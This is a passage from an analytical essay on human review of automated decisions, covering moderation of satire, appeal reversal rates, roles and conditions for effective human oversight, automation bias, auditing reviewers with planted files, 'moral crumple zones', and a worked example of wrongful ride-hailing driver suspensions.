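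These averages combine human and automated decisions, and could hide poor results for satire. If 90% of removals were spam and similar material, and 95% of those were correct, the overall figure would be 91% even if only 55% of the rest were correct. To show how well its systems handle irony, Meta would have to publish separate figures for hateful conduct, and ideally for posts whose authors say they were joking.

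Reversal rates are easier to find but much harder to interpret. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. Out-of-court bodies overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* reports that one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, ruled against the platforms in more than three-quarters of its decisions up to August 2025.

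None of these figures is an error rate, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Suppose two platforms each make 10,000 removals, of which 1,000 are wrong, and both have reviewers who never make mistakes. On the first, appealing takes one click, so 500 people with good cases and 1,500 with bad ones appeal, and the platform reverses 25% of the appealed decisions. On the second, appealing takes an hour, so only 100 people with good cases and 50 with bad ones appeal, and the platform reverses 67%. The second platform looks less accurate, although its software has the same 10% error rate. Its problem is the appeals process, which leaves 900 mistakes uncorrected, compared with 500 on the first.

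A reversal also doesn't always mean that software misread a post. Appeals Centre Europe rules for the user if the platform fails to send it the content. According to its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026), it also hears complaints about posts that platforms left up, so in some reversals the platform had removed too little. Meta restores some posts because circumstances have changed. Conversely, a reviewer who misses the same joke as the software will confirm a wrongful removal, which then counts as a success.

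### If software read irony as well as people

If a future model could see the whole thread and recognise irony as reliably as the best human moderators, the claim that only people can understand context would be false. It would be hard to justify requiring a person to approve each removal for the sake of accuracy, and the EU Court of Justice's reason for not trusting filters with parody would be much weaker. This part of the case for human judgement depends on a weakness in automated systems that may not last, and that may already be mostly gone for common types of joke in English.

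Better reading would not supply facts that are missing from a post. Whether a slur is reclaimed can depend on who wrote it, and an anonymous post may contain no clue. The platform then has to ask the author or decide without knowing. This supports the author's right to be asked, though software could do the asking.

It also would not settle cases that divide careful human readers. At best, a model might accurately predict that six in ten readers would take a comment as satire. As with filter settings, people at the platform or in the legislature would still have to decide how much wrongful removal to accept.

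Even a model as good as the best moderators would still make some mistakes, and because one model would be judging everyone, it would repeat them across millions of posts. An author who appeals needs a second opinion that doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. Another company's model might provide that, but if the two models disagree, someone still has to decide which reading the platform will act on and answer to the author for that decision.

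## How review arrangements are built and where they fail

The person who handles that author's appeal might be there to catch the software's mistakes or merely to take the blame for them, and the two jobs call for different arrangements. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain that lawmakers rarely specify which job they want done. Legislators who worry about something software does badly tend to add a person who does it well, assuming that the combination will have the strengths of both. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". In practice, adding software changes the person's job, often into one that people do badly, such as watching for rare errors.

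Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles that a person might fill, sometimes several at once. The table applies these roles to the ride-hailing company. Crootof and colleagues discuss what some of the roles require, and the table extends that discussion to all nine.

| Role | What the person does for the company or driver | What the role requires |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Notices that a closed bridge explains a detour | Evidence the software lacked, and power to change the result |
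| Resilience | Stops the software when it starts suspending everyone | An alarm, a stop button and practice |
| Justificatory | Explains why the company suspended the driver | Insight into the software's result, but no power to change it |
| Dignitary | Gives the driver a person's attention | Time and direct contact |
| Accountability | Answers for the decision | Real control over it |
| Stand-in | Shows that the company has done something | Presence |
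| Friction | Slows suspensions down | A limit on the pace |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a job | A job |
| Interface | Enters the driver's story and passes on the result | Familiarity with the system |

An arrangement that suits one of these roles can be bad for another. A reviewer correcting errors should ideally study the file before seeing the fraud score, whereas one explaining the suspension needs to know how the software produced it. A back office might correct many mistakes without any driver speaking to a person, while a friendly call centre with no power over accounts would let drivers speak to someone but leave the mistakes in place. Friction limits the damage if the software suddenly goes wrong, but it also lengthens the wait for a driver trying to get back to work.

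People also disguise some of these purposes. The Social Science Research Council reports that unions regard human-in-the-loop laws as a vital protection for workers who might lose their jobs. That is a legitimate aim, but Crootof and colleagues point out that professions often defend their jobs by claiming to catch errors. A legislature whose real aim was accuracy could demand better software instead. Legislators should say so when they want to protect jobs, because the people affected by the decisions may suffer more mistakes as a result.

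*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) offers the most useful checklist for the corrective role. They argue that a person needs four things to oversee a system effectively: the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own attention and actions, and the intention to do the job properly. A reviewer who can cancel a suspension but is half asleep fails the third condition, and one who dislikes immigrant drivers fails the fourth. Sterz and colleagues assume that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, so their conditions fit correction and resilience better than dignity. A company can undermine each condition through ordinary decisions about how review works.

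### Which cases reach a person

When staff cannot study every case, the software often selects the ones they see, deciding the cases it scores with confidence and sending staff the rest. Sterz and colleagues describe a formal version called conformal prediction, in which the software produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The software decides if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. In some tasks, this made decisions more accurate.

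When only uncertain cases go to a human, the software's confident mistakes go unreviewed. A 95% guarantee of this kind is an average over all cases, so it can hide a small group for whom the software is usually wrong. Suppose a driver avoids a closed bridge every day for a month. The software sees only repeated long detours, and it might assign a fraud score of 97% and suspend the account without involving anyone. A driver with only two odd trips gets a score of 60% and a human reviewer. The honest driver with the most consistent explanation is then the least likely to reach a person. Auditors can detect this problem only by checking files nobody reviewed. If 5% of a random sample of confident suspensions are wrong when the scores implied 1%, staff are reviewing the wrong files.

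People can instead decide in advance where to trust the software. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) asked 240 online workers to write keyword rules for a model that detects toxic comments. The model could act on a comment only if it contained one of those keywords. The rules made the model's flags more precise, whether it had been trained on similar comments or on a different kind. The combination also beat keyword rules used alone when the training comments were similar, but did worse than them when the training comments were different. A platform that moves a model from one community to another should therefore expect to rewrite the rules and test them.

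Keywords would do little to distinguish the ironic post from a sincere one, because both use the same words. A rule that barred the model from deciding on posts about the Armenian genocide would protect the satirist, but it would also send every sincere denial to the moderators.

Another option is to let the affected people choose which decisions a human reviews, by appealing. *How AI can learn from the law* (Cohen, Babic and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach, putting humans in the loop only on appeal. It fails when people with good cases don't appeal, perhaps because they didn't understand the notice. A low appeal rate may just mean that people accept the decisions. It is more worrying if drivers who use the app in Arabic appeal a third as often as those who use it in French, and an audit finds that the software is equally accurate for both.

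### What the reviewer sees, and when

A reviewer who sees a fraud score of 93% before opening the file will tend to notice whatever fits that score. Sterz and colleagues discuss two remedies. The company can make reviewers think about the case for a while before they decide, which seems to reduce the effect somewhat, although people like the system less. The company can also withhold the score until the reviewer has reached a provisional view.

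Hiding the score is only a partial solution, because reviewers know that the software has flagged every file in their queue. To fix this, the company would have to mix in files that the software did not flag, which takes staff time but also shows whether reviewers can tell the two apart. A quicker test is to show the same file to different reviewers with different scores. If 90% of them confirm the suspension when the score shown is 93%, and only 50% do when it is 60%, reviewers are basing much of their decision on the score.

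Reviewers also need information that the software did not have. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates the risk of an operation on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The estimate may be right for most patients but badly wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. A doctor who knows the patient would realise this, but a reviewer who sees only the software's inputs could check its arithmetic and still miss the problem.

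Much of the missing information has to come from the affected person, so how an organisation contacts people matters. Michigan's MiDAS system sent people accused of benefit fraud an automatic questionnaire, often to a mailbox they did not check. If they did not reply, the state began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. After a lawsuit, Michigan agreed to involve a person in every fraud finding. But if the reviewer sees only "no response", the finding will probably stand. A phone call might show that the claimant never received the questionnaire.

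Crick therefore treats notice, reasons and a way to challenge the decision as part of the same system as the reviewer's controls. Two of Crick's three tests for human involvement are whether the people running the system can control it and whether they have the authority to act. The third, contestability, concerns the person affected by the decision. A company can check for failures of contestability by reading its reviewers' notes. If the reviewers have cancelled hundreds of suspensions without ever citing a fact that was missing from the software's data, they are probably not hearing from drivers.

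### Authority, time and incentives

Reviewers who have formal authority to overrule a system can easily be deterred from using it. Many American states require doctors to consult a database when they prescribe controlled drugs such as opioids, and its software produces a risk score for the patient. Crootof and colleagues report that Appriss, the company behind the score, insisted that it was not meant to replace the doctor's diagnosis. Researchers worry that the score wrongly flags cancer patients, who may see several doctors for good reasons. Doctors are free in theory to overrule the score, but those who prescribe to a patient with a high one risk prosecution for overprescribing.

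Sterz and colleagues warn that reviewers who must file a report whenever they override the software may let a wrong result stand because they doubt they can explain the override well enough. An organisation that wants a record could also require a short reason for confirming a result, so that neither choice is easier. A sharp fall in overrides just after a new reporting rule would suggest that the rule is deterring reviewers, unless the software improved at the same time.

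A reviewer may also have another duty that conflicts with reviewing. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who is supposed to correct unfairness in hiring software while inviting only the best candidates to interview. Similarly, a reviewer in a fraud department with a monthly target for money saved has a reason to leave doubtful suspensions in place. Moving the reviewer to a department without that target would remove the conflict at little cost.

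Boredom can also lead reviewers to do more than approve everything. Sterz and colleagues note that people in badly designed jobs sometimes overrule a system just to feel needed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on their four conditions using research on what makes work satisfying. It concedes that designers may not be able to stop people with bad intentions, but argues that a motivating job makes good intentions more likely. This seems right, though even a motivated reviewer would miss a lot with only 30 seconds per file.

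Time is the easiest of these things to measure. If a company gives its staff 200 hours to review 10,000 files, they have 72 seconds for each. That is far more than the 1.2 seconds Cigna's doctors averaged, but not enough to read a driver's explanation and check a road closure. Averages can mislead, however. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each of nine obvious cases and ten minutes on a difficult one averages 69 seconds a file, and may be doing the job well. A regulator should ask for the full distribution of review times, and particularly the times for files with a driver's explanation. If those files take no longer than the rest, probably no one is reading the explanations.

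### Who checks the reviewers

An override rate close to zero is the best-known warning sign, but it means little without an estimate of how often the software is wrong. If reviewers reverse one suspension in 1,000, they may be doing everything they should when about one in 1,000 is wrong, but they are missing at least 98% of the errors when one in 20 is wrong. To estimate the error rate, the company has to have someone else examine a random sample more thoroughly.

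It can also plant files whose correct answers it already knows, much as airport security inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans. Planted files measure how many errors reviewers catch. They also give reviewers something to find when real errors are rare, which matters because people who watch a highly reliable system become complacent and lose concentration, as Lehle and Kaesmayr point out in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone* (2026). Lehle and Kaesmayr would rather decide in advance where a person must keep authority than rely on that person to spot errors afterwards.

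The planted files should include many correct suspensions as well as wrong ones. Suppose reviewers reverse 60 of 100 wrong suspensions and 4 of 100 correct ones. The true reversal rate for the wrong ones is probably between 50% and 70%, which is precise enough for most purposes. For the correct ones, it could plausibly be anything from 1% to 10%. When the great majority of suspensions are correct, that range could mean anything from a few mistaken reversals to a great many.

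The people who run these checks also need to be checked. Crick cites a 2024 article by Laux on "institutionalised distrust", which shifts attention from the individual reviewer to the institution around them. The idea comes from democratic theory. People can trust a government partly because its rules guard against incompetent or corrupt officials, which is why democracies have fixed terms, juries and courts of appeal. For human oversight, this means an organisation should have to show that its reviewers are competent and honest rather than assume it.

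Some of these safeguards work against each other. An auditor who depends on a company for repeat business may go easy on it, so a regulator could require companies to change auditors every few years. But each new auditor has to learn the system from scratch. Panels can cancel out individual prejudices, but their members can talk one another into a mistake. A panel of two can prevent one corrupt or careless person from acting alone, but it has no majority when its members disagree. In the driver's case, a second reviewer who decides without seeing the first one's answer is probably worth the cost only if the two would often disagree.

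Some older industries have detailed rules of this kind. American railway regulations require designers of automatic train controls to consider how much information an operator can process, and to give the operator timely feedback about what the system has done and why. Companies must also write down how well they expect people to perform, in a form they can later compare with experience. A ride-hailing company could do the same at little cost. If it assumes that reviewers catch 60% of wrongful suspensions, but they catch only 20% of those in the planted files, it would have to change the arrangement or stop presenting it as a safeguard. Crootof and colleagues caution that railways are regulated this heavily because failures kill people, and that such regulation may not be worth its cost elsewhere. But a written assumption and an annual test seem a modest requirement for decisions about people's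 livelihoods.

### Reviewers for show, and reviewers who take the blame

People outside an organisation usually cannot see how its review arrangements work. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) distinguishes whether a human is involved in a decision from whether one appears to be. A decision can look fully automated when a human is involved, or look as though a human is involved when none is.

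In what they call "skeuomorphic humanity", a person seems to make the decision, but software makes it. (A skeuomorph is a feature that survives only as decoration, like the shutter sound on a phone camera.) Their example is a clerk at a vehicle licensing office who rejects a digital copy of an insurance card because the rules require paper. The clerk looks like someone who might listen to a good argument, but has no authority to make an exception. Similarly, a suspended driver who gets an email signed "Anna from the safety team" may spend an evening writing to Anna, when only a complaint about the software or a lawsuit could change anything.

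In "faux automation", people do work that seems to be automatic. In 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, an assistant that phoned businesses to make bookings. A year later, it admitted to the New York Times that humans started about a quarter of the calls and stepped in during about 15% of those the software began. Mistaking human decisions for automated ones misdirects complaints. Human moderators removed the real "Two buttons" comment, but a user who assumed that software had done it might have campaigned for more human moderators, when better instructions for the existing ones would have helped more.

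Brennan-Marquez and colleagues accept that giving an automated system a human appearance can be harmless or even kind, as when a care robot comforts an elderly patient. It is much harder to justify when someone needs to know whom to persuade. A company can run a simple test by counting the outcomes that the person named in its letters changed in the past year. If there were none, the letters should not suggest that this person made the decisions.

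A powerless reviewer can also shield a system's builders from blame when something goes wrong. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. An employee sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but they charged the employee, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the case to illustrate how people may blame someone who had only limited control over an automated system. It calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the system and its builders, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

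Elish's other cases show that the person at the controls may really have made mistakes. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shut off emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor, and part of its core melted. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water level, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also put up with a recurring fault for weeks. Newspapers mostly reported human error, and even the presidential commission, which criticised the plant's management, wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor.

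Sterz and colleagues' conditions help to separate fair blame from unfair blame because, in their view, the first three (power, knowledge and self-control) also make someone morally responsible. A reviewer who had the driver's explanation, enough time and a working cancel button, and still confirmed the suspension, deserves some of the blame. One who had 20 seconds and no access to the explanation deserves very little, whatever their job description. If the company responds to a scandal by dismissing or retraining its reviewers but keeps the same software, targets and staffing, it has probably used them as a crumple zone and blamed the wrong people.

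### An invented month of suspensions

This example uses invented figures to show what is at stake in choosing between these arrangements. Software suspends 10,000 drivers in a month, and 500 of the suspensions are wrong. Reviewers spend ten minutes on each case. They reverse 60% of the wrong suspensions and 4% of the right ones. If drivers had to request a review, 40% of the wrongly suspended and 10% of the rightly suspended would do so.

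| | No review | Review of every case | Review on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 0 | 10,000 | 1,150 |
| Staff time | 0 | about 1,667 hours | about 192 hours |
| Wrongful suspensions corrected | 0 | 300 | 120 |
| Honest drivers still suspended | 500 | 200 | 380 |
| Cheats wrongly reinstated | 0 | 380 | 38 |
| Total errors remaining | 500 | 580 | 418 |

Reviewing every case produces the most errors overall but leaves the fewest honest drivers suspended. Compared with review on request, it reinstates 180 more honest drivers and 342 more cheats, so it does less harm only if suspending an honest driver is at least 1.9 times as bad as reinstating a cheat. Many people would say it is, especially for drivers who live on their fares. The extra reviews take about eight staff hours for each additional honest driver reinstated. At $30 an hour, that costs roughly $250, which may be less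 than the driver would lose in a week. If the company delays suspensions until the reviews are finished, honest drivers don't lose income in the meantime, but cheats also keep driving.

Huq would probably start with the rise from 500 errors to 580, because there human review made decisions worse. He might prefer to spend the extra 1,475 hours repairing the software. If faulty GPS data caused half of the wrongful suspensions, fixing it would prevent about 250 a month. Review on request is harder for him to criticise here, since it reduces the total to 418. He could still ask whether the 200 honest drivers who appealed were mostly the ones who write confidently.

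Whether the company respected the right to be heard of the 300 wrongly suspended drivers who never asked for a review depends on the notice it sent them. If they received a clear notice and chose not to reply, they had a chance to be heard. If the notice was vague or in a language they could not read, the company denied them that chance, and the low number of reviews does not show that the process succeeded. Another 80 honest drivers asked for a review and lost. They are still out of work, but they have no complaint under this right if someone properly considered their reasons.

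Supporters of a separate right to a human decision disagree about these figures. On Shany's version, review on request could be enough if it were accessible and effective, which is doubtful when 60% of the wrongly suspended never use it. The role-reversibility argument would favour having a person decide all 10,000 cases, but it applies better to juries than to companies. The argument from mercy affects how to count the 38 reinstated cheats, because if a reviewer knew that a driver had cheated and excused it because the driver had had a desperate month, the reinstatement was a choice rather than an error.

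If the example involved posts instead of drivers, the main concern for freedom of expression would be the 380 lawful posts that stay down. Defenders of free expression would want the platform to leave doubtful posts up until someone had reviewed them, except where the danger was serious. Under a lawful-reading rule, which goes further, reviewers would restore anything with a plausible innocent meaning. If they then restored 80% of the lawful posts and 20% of the unlawful ones they reviewed, review on request would restore 160 lawful posts instead of 120, and 190 unlawful ones instead of 38. Restoring more unlawful posts might be reasonable if it protected jokes, but not if those unlawful posts were threats.

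The figures also depend on things the company can change. If a clearer notice and a one-click form made both groups twice as likely to ask for a review, reviewers would handle 2,300 cases in about 383 hours. They would correct 240 wrongful suspensions and wrongly reinstate 76 cheats, leaving 336 errors, fewer than under any arrangement in the table.

Counting overrides would not show whether the reviewers were accurate. When they review every case, they reverse 680 suspensions, or 6.8%, which looks reasonable. Reviewers who reversed 6.8% of the files at random would have the same override rate, but they would correct only 34 wrongful suspensions and reinstate 646 cheats. The company needs the planted files to tell accurate reviewers from random ones.

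A review can also help drivers who never ask for one. When a reviewer finds that a closed bridge explains one driver's detours, the company can search for everyone else it suspended for detours on the same route that week and reopen their files.
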